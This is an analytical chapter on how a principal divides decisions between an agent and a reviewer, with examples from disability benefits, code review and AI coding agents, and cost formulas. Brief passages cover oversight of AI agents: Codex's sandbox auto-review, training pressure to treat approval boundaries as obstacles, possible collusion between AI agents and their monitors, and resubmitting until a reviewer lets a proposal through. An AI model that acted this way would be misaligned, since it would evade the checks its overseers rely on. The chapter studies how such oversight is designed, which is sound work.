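# Dividing decisions between an agent and a reviewer

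## What is being divided, and between whom

Delegation means handing decisions to someone else. A ministry delegates to its local offices, a hospital to its junior doctors, a football league to its referees, and a growing number of firms to AI systems. Most of them also arrange a second look. Appeal courts, tax audits, second readings of X-rays and video replays exist because the first decision is sometimes wrong, but reviewing takes time and introduces mistakes of its own.

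Dividing decisions between an agent and a reviewer involves three parties. The *principal* is the person or body that designs the arrangement, and the other two act on its behalf. The *agent* makes the first decision. The *reviewer* checks that decision, before or after it takes effect. The agent and the reviewer can each be a person, an office or an AI system.

### A benefits office and a coding agent

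The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits, but state offices examine the applications and approve or refuse them. Federal law requires SSA to check at least half of approved adult claims before the approvals take effect. In fiscal year 2024, according to SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, federal reviewers checked 354,496 approvals, or 51.3% of the total, along with about 3,700 decisions to continue an existing benefit. They sent back about 14,700 cases. SSA expects the state offices to reverse about 5,700 of these, and about 3,200 of the reversals to stand after applicants appeal. The state examiner is the agent, the federal checker is the reviewer, and the principal is the benefit programme or, more strictly, the Congress that wrote its rules.

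The other case comes from software, where programmers now give much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. Codex, a coding agent made by OpenAI, works by default inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit some of them and run local commands. Actions outside the sandbox, such as network calls, need permission, which used to mean interrupting the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate AI model approves or denies these requests instead. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the second model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the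 user. The user is the principal in the sense that the work is hers, though OpenAI designed the review.

When code is finished, its author usually submits the changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they join the shared codebase. Increasingly, a model does this review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company up to April 2026, by which time its AI tools were writing most of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

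### The principal's four choices

The principal has to settle which decisions the reviewer checks, how much effort goes into each check, what the reviewer may do about a decision she thinks is wrong, and how to reward the agent and the reviewer.

The *review rate* is the share of decisions that the reviewer checks. A principal can also choose *which* decisions are checked. SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) explains that a predictive model draws the sample from the approvals most likely to be incorrect. Refusals get a similar targeted review only at the agency's discretion. In Codex, the sandbox boundary determines which decisions are reviewed. An agent can also ask someone to review a decision or take it over, which is called *escalation*. Codex does this whenever it requests permission to act outside the sandbox.

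The effort put into a review is easy to overlook because an organisation chart doesn't show it. SSA spent about $60 million directly on its 2024 reviews, or roughly $170 each. OpenAI runs its reviewing model at a low reasoning setting, although more powerful models did better in its own tests.

A reviewer's power can range from giving advice to replacing the decision with her own. SSA's reviewers return a deficient case to the state office, which corrects it. The model that reviews Codex can block an action but does not rewrite it. It gives a reason with each denial, which lets Codex look for another approach. Repeated denials end the run.

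Rewards shape behaviour before any review takes place. A state office must correct the errors that SSA finds in its targeted reviews of refusals, but those errors do not count against the office's accuracy record, so the consequences of a mistake for the office depend on which check finds it. For an AI system, the counterpart of pay is training. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They therefore give the judgement about that boundary to a separate model with a narrower job.

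### How each party can be wrong

On a yes-or-no question, an agent can wrongly approve or wrongly refuse. The *error rate* is the share of its decisions that are wrong in either direction, by the principal's standard. The two kinds of error seldom do equal harm, and they seldom harm the same people. Each lasting reversal in SSA's 2024 reviews saves the federal government roughly $290,000 over the claimant's lifetime (the agency's total estimate divided by the number of cases). A wrong refusal causes the government no such loss, but it leaves a disabled person without an income. That person can appeal, whereas someone who is approved by mistake has no reason to complain.

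The reviewer can fail by missing an error or by changing a decision that was right.

| | Reviewer lets the decision stand | Reviewer changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent was right** | Correct decision, at the price of a review | Wrongful reversal |
| **Agent was wrong** | Uncaught error | Caught error, which someone must repair |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong decisions under review that the reviewer detects and corrects. The definition requires correction because, when a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can spot a mistake and replace it with another. A *wrongful reversal* is a correct decision that the reviewer turns into a wrong one. An *uncaught error* is a wrong decision that takes effect, whether the reviewer missed it or never saw it.

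These definitions assume that somebody knows the right answer, which is often hard to establish in practice. SSA estimates that about 2,500 of its 5,700 reversals will not survive appeal. Some of those are presumably wrongful reversals, but the totals don't distinguish them from sound reversals that the appeal body may have got wrong, or from cases that may have looked different once the applicant produced more evidence.

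### Why not review everything?

If the agent is sometimes wrong and the reviewer catches most errors, checking every decision seems safe, but it takes a lot of time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Using AI for review may not solve this, since developers in the survey who did so found it no easier to keep up. However, this is only a correlation, and developers who were already struggling may have been the most eager to try it.

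Review also introduces errors when the reviewer reverses a correct decision. As an agent becomes more accurate, there are more correct decisions to reverse by mistake and fewer errors to catch.

An agent who expects a check may take more care, or may take less because someone else will find the mistakes. SSA mentions greater thoroughness among state examiners as a likely benefit of its feedback, but leaves it out of the estimate that its reviews save about $12 for every $1 they cost. Reviewers also react to their workload. As it rose at He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment held steady at around half. A reviewer may read good work carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures do not prove neglect. The pattern does fit the distinction in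 Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A reviewer who approves whatever arrives retains formal authority but gives real authority to the agent.

Too much review can even lead people to get rid of it. OpenAI found that users tired of constant permission requests switched to a mode with no sandbox, or wrote standing exceptions so broad that they made the rule meaningless. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python".

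Theoretical work supports the suspicion that a blanket rule is a bad one. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models a principal who must pick one of many options. She can pay to inspect any of them, and to consult an agent who sees all their values but may lie. If only one option in a thousand is good, inspecting them one by one costs far too much, but the agent can name the good one and the principal can confirm it with a single inspection. Always inspecting the agent's proposal also fails, because when inspection is expensive enough, taking an option without inspecting it does better. There is no limit to how far the rule can fall short of the best possible arrangement. If consulting the agent is free, the principal can guarantee at least a third of the best achievable result by using whichever of two rules has the higher expected value: inspect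 the agent's one proposal, or take the option with the highest average value without inspecting it.

### A running example

An office makes 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer is available to check as many of them as the office likes.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 5% (50 decisions wrong, 950 right) |
| Time for one review | 8 minutes |
| Catch rate | 80% |
| Wrongful reversals | 2% of the correct decisions under review |
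| Cost of an uncaught error | 600 minutes |
| Cost of repairing a caught error | 10 minutes |

Harm and effort are both measured in minutes of work so that they can be compared. A wrongful reversal also puts a wrong decision into effect, so it counts as the same 600 minutes of harm. The example is deliberately simple and makes three assumptions that do not hold in real offices: wrong approvals and wrong refusals do equal harm, nobody can tell beforehand which decisions are doubtful, and neither party changes its behavior because of the other.

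The office's *break-even error rate* is the error rate at which reviewing one more decision costs as much as it saves. If the agent's error rate is lower than that, the office is better off not reviewing its decisions at all.

### Where the theory comes from

The economic theory of delegation began with a principal who limits an agent's decisions in advance instead of reviewing them. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984. In Holmström's problem, the agent knows something the principal does not, their preferences differ somewhat, and she cannot use payments to align them. She can only limit the decisions he may take. Suppose a department head knows the right budget for a project. His director knows only that it lies between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely, and that the head always wants 10 more than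 is right. If the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual and right budgets, her best rule is to allow anything up to 90. When the right figure is below 80, the head overspends by 10. When it is above 80, he chooses 90, which is the average of the figures from 80 to 100, so the budget is right on average in that range. If he wanted 20 more than is right, the best cap would be 80. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) solves the problem in more general form and shows that a simple permitted range is optimal when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

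The rule works only if the director sticks to it. When the head asks for 60, the director can infer that the right figure is 50, and she would rather order 50. But if the head expects her to do that, he will not ask for 60. *Commitment* is her ability to bind herself in advance to a policy she would later prefer to drop. Review policies also depend on commitment, because a promise to check has little effect if the principal will prefer to skip the check when the time comes.

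In the 1980s Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied organisations whose members are honest but fallible. A separate line of work, on the *inspection game*, has an agent choose whether to cut corners while a reviewer chooses whether to spend resources on a check. Researchers now apply this older theory to overseeing AI systems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats one AI system that solves tasks and another that audits it as players in an inspection game. The UK government's AI Security Institute cites Holmström in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, and lists collusion between AI agents and their monitors as an open problem. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when to delegate to an AI system at all. They prove that a principal who would delegate any decision needs near-perfect agreement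 between the system's values and her own. For a particular kind of decision, she can accept much more disagreement if the system is accurate enough. The proofs assume ideally rational parties, which neither people nor present AI systems are.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A model shows what follows from its assumptions. It can identify the quantities that matter and rule out arrangements that look sensible, but it cannot supply the error rates of an actual office.

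Researchers use experiments to test cause and effect. If they assign people at random to work with or without a reviewer, for example, they can be fairly confident that the reviewer caused any difference in the results. But these experiments are less realistic than ordinary work, and an hour's task for a small payment reveals little about someone who has been approving files for ten years. Experiments with AI systems allow more control, since the researcher can plant an error and run the same case a thousand times. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

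Records of systems in use have the real stakes that experiments lack, but they are the easiest evidence to misread. SSA's reviewers changed 1.6% of the approvals they checked. A predictive model selects the doubtful approvals for review, so this figure is not the error rate of all approvals. It also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, so it is not the error rate of the checked approvals either. Leaving wrongful reversals aside, reviewers would change 1.6% of approvals if they caught every error of an agent who is wrong 1.6% of the time, or half the errors of an agent who is wrong 3.2% of the time.

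The results from the software company are similarly hard to explain. Human review declined, yet the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. Perhaps automated reviews filled the gap, or perhaps human reviewers had not been catching many mistakes. But developers revert only the mistakes they notice and choose to undo, and He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

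## Which decisions to review and how carefully

Suppose the agent makes mistakes at a steady rate and the reviewer catches a steady share of them, whatever review policy the principal chooses. The principal then only has to compare the resources a review uses with the harm it prevents.

### The value of one review

Write q for the agent's error rate, s for the catch rate and w for the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Let c be the cost of a wrong decision that takes effect, R the cost of repairing a caught error, and k the cost of the review itself. The net value of one review is then

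q × s × (c − R) − (1 − q) × w × c − k

In the running example, catching errors saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 590 = 23.6 minutes per review. Wrongful reversals lose 0.95 × 0.02 × 600 = 11.4 minutes, and the review itself takes 8 minutes. Each review therefore saves a net 4.2 minutes, or 70 hours over the office's 1,000 decisions. If the agent were wrong only 4% of the time, each review would lose about 0.6 minutes.

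Setting the value to zero and solving for q gives the break-even error rate:

(k + w × c) / (s × (c − R) + w × c)

For the office, the threshold is 20/484, or about 4.1%. If the reviewer never changed a correct decision to a wrong one, it would be 8/472, or about 1.7%, so more than half of the threshold comes from her mistakes and the rest from her time. Full review reduces the number of wrong decisions that take effect from 50 to 29, but the reviewer introduces 19 of those 29.

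High stakes don't always justify a review. If a wrongful reversal does as much harm as an uncaught error, raising c increases the damage from reviewing along with the benefit. However large c becomes, the office's break-even rate never falls below w/(s + w), which is 2.4%. If the agent's error rate is lower than that, reviewing his decisions increases the number of wrong ones, even if the reviewer works for free. This limit doesn't apply when the two harms differ. For example, passing a cracked aircraft part may cause a crash, which is far worse than losing the price of a sound part scrapped by mistake. If a wrongful reversal in the office wasted 60 minutes instead of 600, the break-even rate would drop to 1.9%.

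The result is also sensitive to numbers that few offices know. At a 5% error rate, if the reviewer wrongly changes 3% of correct decisions instead of 2%, the gain of 4.2 minutes becomes a loss of 1.5 minutes.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on industrial quality, made the same comparison for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it, a manufacturer should divide the cost of inspecting one incoming part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the share of defective parts is below that ratio, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if it is above. This is the formula above for an inspector who catches every defect and never rejects a sound part.

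In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so testing lost the company almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store can check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later costs $500. The break-even rate is 0.05%, and since 0.1% of transactions contain a mistake, the store should check them all.

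The rule is to inspect every part or none because nothing distinguishes one part from the next. Every review in the running example is worth 4.2 minutes, so reviewing half the decisions captures half the gain. Mistakes by the inspector change the break-even rate but give no reason to review only some of the decisions. The argument holds only if the costs of separate decisions add up and inspecting one decision reveals nothing about the others. If an agent has misread a regulation and decided a whole batch wrongly, ten reviews may be enough to expose the problem, and a sample is then worth far more than its share of the total gain.

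Deming used the rule to argue against acceptance sampling, which means testing a few items from each delivery and accepting or rejecting the whole delivery based on the result. Baudin (2017) recounts that Deming thought this wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get a defective product. Baudin describes an alternative in which a company accepts trusted suppliers' deliveries without inspection and inspects everything from new or doubtful suppliers until the situation improves.

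Even where the rule favours no inspection, occasional inspection is still necessary. The rule uses an average defect rate, which means little if the supplier's process is drifting, so SPC for Excel advises inspecting often enough to know that the process is stable. These inspections measure the error rate, so they can be worthwhile even if the errors they catch would not justify the expense. Partial checking can also influence an agent who adjusts his behaviour to the chance of a check, an effect the rule doesn't include.

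### Sorting decisions by risk

Most offices can tell some doubtful decisions from routine ones. Suppose that 200 of the office's 1,000 decisions carry a 17% risk of error and the other 800 carry a 2% risk. The expected total is still 50 errors. With the office's numbers, the value of a review is 484q − 20 minutes, where q is the risk of error. That is about 62 minutes for a doubtful decision and −10 minutes for a routine one.

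| Policy | Reviewer's time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Review all 1,000 | 8,000 minutes | 4,200 minutes |
| Review the 200 doubtful decisions | 1,600 minutes | 12,456 minutes |

Deming's rule still holds within each group, but across the whole office it now means reviewing any decision whose own risk of error exceeds 4.1%. Sorting nearly triples the gain and uses a fifth of the time. It helps only because the groups fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If their error rates were 4.5% and 6%, the office would review both and gain nothing from sorting them. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally alert in both groups, although people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

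The threshold applies to the risk that the principal can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who either decides for herself or hands the decision to a machine without checking the result. She observes some features of each case and the machine observes others. Cases that look alike to her form a category, and she has to delegate all or none of the category based on the machine's average performance in it.

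In this model, the machine that is most accurate by itself may not be the best one to work with, and the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. If people use the agent only for personal trips, its designer should stop training it on business trips and improve it on personal ones. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general.

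The same reasoning applies to review, where an agent whose mistakes are easy to locate can be more useful than a more accurate one. The office's present agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are spread evenly. Under full review, the office loses 25,800 minutes to errors, repairs and reviewing. Another agent might be wrong 6% of the time but make 42 of his 60 errors in a recognisable group of 100 decisions. With that agent the office would lose 17,672 minutes, because the reviewer could check those 100 decisions and skip the other 900.

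### Working within a fixed budget

Reviewer hours are often fixed and too few to cover every worthwhile review. The principal should then rank cases by value per minute of review. Suppose a long file takes 40 minutes to review and has a 30% risk of error, and a short file takes 8 minutes and has a 12% risk. With the office's other numbers unchanged, reviewing the long file gains about 93 minutes and reviewing the short one about 38. The short file should still rank higher, because it gains 4.8 minutes per minute of review, against 2.3 for the long one. With 800 minutes available, the reviewer can gain 1,864 minutes from 20 long files or 3,808 from 100 short ones.

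A tight budget therefore raises the threshold for review. A case that would justify a review on its own may have to wait because reviewing another case is a better use of the time. A legal quota can lower the threshold. SSA can review the riskiest approvals first, but it must continue down the list until it has filled its 50% quota, whether or not the last reviews are worth the time.

### Letting the agent pass on doubtful cases

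The agent is often the first to detect that a case is doubtful. In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, derived a rule for when such a machine should refuse to answer. The machine calculates the probability of each possible character, reports the most likely one if it is probable enough, and otherwise rejects the case, leaving it to a person. If a wrong answer costs c and a rejection costs d, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds d/c. For example, if correcting a misread character costs 50 cents and having a clerk read it costs 5 cents, the machine should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

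Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes how errors fall as a machine rejects more cases and passes them on. The machine first rejects the cases it is most likely to get wrong, so the earliest rejections prevent the most errors. When it rejects any case with more than a 10% chance of error, each further rejection prevents a tenth of an error on average. At a threshold of 2%, each prevents only a fiftieth.

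In Chow's problem, each rejection carries a fixed penalty. In the running example, the reviewer might also miss an error or spoil a correct answer when the agent hands her a case. Including the penalty and these risks gives the earlier error threshold of 4.1%, so the agent should decide alone when he is at least 95.9% confident and escalate otherwise.

This works only if his confidence is calibrated, meaning that he is right 95% of the time when he claims 95% confidence. If he claims 98% and is right only 90% of the time, he keeps cases in which a review would have gained 28 minutes each. The rule also cannot uncover mistakes he feels sure about, so a principal who relies on it needs another way to find them. It ignores differences in the reviewer's skill as well. Computer scientists have since developed "learning to defer" methods, which train a system to decide which cases to hand over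 by comparing its own likely performance with that of the person who would receive them.

### Asking for part of a judgement

A long file contains many judgements, and the reviewer may need to make only a few of them. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which ones, using scientific peer review as the example. An AI model scores a paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of its evidence. A person can give her own judgement on a few aspects, and a statistical model combines both sets of judgements to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it on a ten-point scale.

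In the simplest version of the theory, the value of asking a person about an aspect is how much human judgements of it vary in ways the AI's scores don't explain, multiplied by the square of how strongly that unexplained part predicts the final score. The size of the disagreement between human and AI doesn't matter. If the AI always scores originality two points too high, the statistical model can subtract two and nobody needs to ask. Asking is worthwhile when the AI gives nearly every paper the same originality score while human opinions range widely, provided that originality affects the final score.

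The researchers tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's scores missed the actual average by about 0.70 points. Human judgements on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481. Combining the AI scores with human judgements on just three aspects reduced it slightly further, to 0.475, and results with two other AI models came within 0.013 points of full human review. Asking about the aspects on which human and AI were expected to disagree most did clearly worse. Choosing aspects by importance alone was often worse than choosing at random.

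For papers in this collection, the rule nearly always selected the same three aspects: the evidence for the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed checklist would have worked just as well, though the calculation helped identify what to put on it.

The researchers used a language model to extract judgements from published reviews rather than collecting new ones. The target for the predictions was the average of the scores in those same reviews, which favours the method. In a stricter test, the researchers took the judgements from one review and the target score from the others, and three aspects still recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten provided. The study does not estimate the time saved, since a reviewer has to read most of a paper before judging any aspect of it.

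The rule never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. An aspect that rarely affects the score has almost no value by this measure, even if a rare ethical failure would be very serious. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge, and that it also send a random share of papers for full review to catch mistakes the AI makes repeatedly.

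### How long to look

So far we have assumed that every review takes 8 minutes, but a reviewer can also glance at a file or spend an hour on it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the choice of how long to spend using the theory of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a target exists and someone searches for it steadily, with no better idea of where to look next, the chance that she still hasn't found it shrinks by the same proportion every minute.

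Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there. After V minutes of checking, the catch rate is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, an eight-minute check catches 80% of errors, as in the running example. Lijo assumes that a piece of work contains at most one error that matters, that repairs succeed, and that the reviewer doesn't raise false alarms. The total expected cost of checking for V minutes is the checking time plus the cost of errors, caught or not:

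V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

One more minute of checking reduces the expected cost of errors by q × (c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ) minutes. With c = 600, R = 10 and an error rate of 5%, the first minute saves about 5.9 minutes. Later minutes save less and less, and the reviewer should stop when another minute saves only one. This happens at

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the agent's error rate is at or below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile.

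| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Uncaught errors, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that, over a wide range, a more accurate agent does not lead to fewer uncaught errors, because the reviewer always checks until the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%. A tenfold reduction in the agent's error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking but does not improve the finished work. The principal can improve quality by making errors easier to find. If links to the source of every figure halved κ to 2.5 minutes, uncaught errors would also fall by half, and the best checking time at a 5% error rate would drop from 8.9 to 6.2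 minutes.

Koopman's original problem was how to divide a limited amount of search effort among many places. His solution was to search only where the target is likely enough to be, and to leave every searched place with the same chance that the target is there but was missed. A reviewer with a stack of files and one afternoon can follow the same rule. If she is so short of time that each minute of review has to save at least three minutes, she should stop reviewing a file when its chance of an undetected error falls to 2.5%, and skip any file that starts below that.

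The lower limit of 0.85% is below the earlier break-even rate of 1.7% because the reviewer can now choose a short check. At a 1% error rate, a 50-second check is worthwhile but an eight-minute review is not. The other earlier rate, 4.1%, was higher because it included wrongful reversals, which this model leaves out. If every check, however short, carried the office's 2% risk of reversing a correct decision, short checks would no longer be worthwhile. The threshold would return to about 4.1%, where the best check takes nearly eight minutes.

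### The cost of trusting too much

A reviewer must decide how long to check without knowing the agent's true error rate. Suppose she thinks the agent is m times more reliable than he is. Lijo shows that, as long as she still checks something, her mistake results in a loss of κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per decision.

If a reviewer believes an agent is wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 10%, she checks each decision for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and appears to be working much faster. But uncaught errors rise from 0.85% to 8.5% of decisions, and once their consequences are counted, the office is 33.5 minutes worse off per decision. The opposite mistake does much less harm. A reviewer who believes an agent is wrong 10% of the time when the true figure is 1% wastes about 7 minutes per decision. Lijo concludes that it is better for a reviewer to overestimate an agent's error rate than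 to underestimate it.

That advice is weaker once wrongful reversals are counted. With the office's 2% risk of one in every check, the office loses about 31 minutes per decision with the trusting reviewer and about 19 with the suspicious one, mainly because the suspicious reviewer keeps reversing good decisions. Suspicion is still the smaller mistake in this example, but the ratio between the losses has fallen from nearly five to one to less than two to one.

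### When to stop checking

The principal can stop checking once the agent's error rate is below the threshold q†, here 0.85%, but she can learn that only by checking. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, there would be a 5% chance of finding no errors in 352 decisions, so she needs 352 consecutive clean audits before she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. In general, she needs about 3/q† clean audits. Higher stakes lower q† and lengthen the trial in proportion. If an uncaught error led to a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, she would need about 3,600 clean audits.

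These numbers assume that audits catch every error. If each audit finds only 80% of errors, the principal needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352. If thorough audits turn up a single error, the agent can still qualify, but the requirement rises from 352 to roughly 560. The record also applies only to the kind of work she audited and to an agent who hasn't changed since. A new member of staff or a new version of an AI model needs a new record, just as Deming's manufacturer can rely on an average only while the supplier's process is stable.

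### What depends on the shape of the search

The exact formulas rest on Koopman's assumption that the chance of finding a remaining error is the same in every minute. Real checking may start slowly, because the reviewer has to understand a file before she can see what is wrong with it, or it may start fast, because she finds the obvious errors first. Lijo tried one curve of each kind. The best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of uncaught errors was no longer constant. With a slow start, the first minutes of checking catch almost no errors, so the reviewer should skip the check unless she can spend long enough to get past them.

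Another assumption is that she keeps reading for the planned time even after she finds an error. If she stops at the first one, uncaught errors are 0.84% of decisions when the agent is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when he is wrong 30% of the time, so a better agent leaves slightly more uncaught errors. The share of uncaught errors also stops being constant when she can finish the search. For example, if she is checking nine figures against their sources, there is nothing left to check after the ninth.

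The finding about trust is more general because it holds for any detection curve. A reviewer who overestimates the agent checks for the same time or less and lets through the same number of errors or more. Only the size of the loss depends on the curve. Lijo has tested two of the predictions on an AI reviewer, but none on people.

### Who should know what

Besides seeking review, a person may pass a decision to someone else because they don't know how to solve the problem. The economist Luis Garicano modeled this kind of division in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers meet some problems more often than others. Learning to solve one kind of problem takes time, and so does helping a colleague who can't solve it. Nobody cheats, and everyone knows which problems they can't solve.

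Workers should learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a specialist. Suppose keeping up with a topic takes 5 hours a year and referring a problem takes 15 minutes of the specialist's time. A worker should learn the topic if it comes up more than 20 times a year. A worker who meets it only twice a year shouldn't, but a specialist who serves 40 such workers meets it 80 times a year, which is often enough to justify learning it.

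Problems that the specialist can't solve go to someone with still rarer knowledge. This creates a pyramid with many generalists at the bottom and fewer people in each layer above. Layers are useful because a worker who can't solve a problem usually can't tell which expert could. Asking the next person up settles most questions and leaves only the rest for the people with the rarest expertise.

Technology can shift decisions toward the specialists or toward the worker, depending on whether it speeds up referrals or learning. If a telephone cuts the time for a referral from 15 minutes to 6, the worker should learn only the topics that come up more than 50 times a year and pass more problems on to the specialists. If a good manual instead cuts the yearly effort of learning a topic from 5 hours to 1, while a referral still takes 15 minutes, he should learn every topic that comes up more than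 4 times a year and make more of the decisions himself.

Workers in Garicano's model always realise when they have made a mistake, so the model leaves out the unnoticed mistakes that review exists to catch. It fits the part of a job in which people know what they don't know. A principal may need both specialists for the problems that the agent hands over and a reviewer for some of those he believes he has solved.

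### Reviews that change later performance

All of these calculations treat skill as fixed, yet people and AI systems can both learn from reviews. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) models an organisation in which four cases arrive each period, and each goes through three stages. An AI system does the work at each stage, and a specialist in that stage can review it. A case succeeds only if all three stages are right. The organisation has time to review one stage of one case per period, and the model runs for 30 periods.

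At the start, each AI system is wrong 40% of the time, and each specialist can correct 40% of the errors she reviews. Each review has a 25% chance of improving the specialist. A successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI system, whose error rate can fall to 25% and then to 10%. A review costs one twelfth of the value of a successful case.

The break-even formula leads to a poor decision here. The first review has a 16% chance of correcting an error, and the other two stages are both right only 36% of the time, so the review adds about 0.058 successful cases, less than its cost of 0.083. An organisation that looked only at the immediate return would never start reviewing, and neither party would improve. It would produce about 17.3 successful cases over the 30 periods, with later cases counting for slightly less than earlier ones. Under the best policy, it reviews in nearly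 every period and produces 29.2 successful cases after subtracting the cost of reviewing.

Much of that gain comes from reviewing at all, but where the reviews go also matters. Choosing a stage at random each time yields 26.3 cases, and the best schedule fixed in advance yields 26.6. The best policy does about 10% better because it responds to what the parties have learned. It reviews the same stage again if the AI system there hasn't improved, and moves to another stage if it has.

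Heydari found that a simple rule gives almost all of the advantage that responding to events has over the best fixed schedule. The organisation reviews the stage with the least accurate AI system, breaks ties in favour of the more capable specialist, and stops when the systems can't improve further, with a small adjustment in the last period. The advantage depends on the AI systems improving, and practice for the specialists makes it larger. It is almost zero when only the specialists learn, and zero when neither the specialists nor the systems do.

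The model assumes that the organisation knows how accurate everyone is and how likely they are to learn. It also assumes that no one forgets anything, so a specialist who reviews nothing for a year is as capable as before. If skills fade without practice, a principal who stops having decisions reviewed because the agent has become reliable may later find that her reviewer can no longer do the job. The paper presents no field data for estimating the size of either effect.

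## What power to give the reviewer

The formula for the value of a review assumes that the reviewer can correct any mistake she finds, but many reviewers cannot. A bank manager who must countersign every loan can stop a bad one, but she never sees the applicants her loan officer turned away. The reviewer's powers determine which of the agent's errors she can correct and which new errors she can introduce.

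### Five kinds of authority

Suppose the agent approves or refuses applications.

| Reviewer's power | Errors she can correct | Errors she can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Veto an approval | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
| Approve what the agent refused | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals |
| Replace the decision | Both | Both |
| Send it back | Both, if the agent then gets it right | Both, if the agent gives in to a mistaken objection |
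| Advise | Both, if the agent listens | Both, if the agent follows bad advice |

SSA's checks on approvals, for example, cannot help an applicant whom the state office wrongly refused.

Sending a decision back demands less of the reviewer than replacing it, because she can recognise a mistake without knowing the right answer. However, the agent may resubmit until something passes. If a reviewer passes 30% of bad proposals and judges each one independently, an agent that submits three bad proposals in a row has a 66% chance of getting one through. The principal therefore needs to limit attempts, as Codex does by ending a run after repeated denials.

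Advice can work better than a veto if the agent can tell sound objections from mistaken ones, but it works worse if he ignores inconvenient objections.

### When both must approve and when either may

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out when a veto is better than a second chance. They were thinking of whole economies, where an inventor rejected by one firm in a market can try another, but a planning bureau's refusal is final. They called an arrangement a *hierarchy* if both parties must approve a project, and a *polyarchy* if either party's approval is enough. The reviewer needs to see only the projects the agent approved in a hierarchy, and only those he refused in a polyarchy.

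If the agent and the reviewer each independently approve a project with probability p, it passes a hierarchy with probability p². It passes a polyarchy if the agent approves it, or if he refuses it and the reviewer approves it, so the probability is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). Suppose each party approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
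|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy | 96% | 51% |

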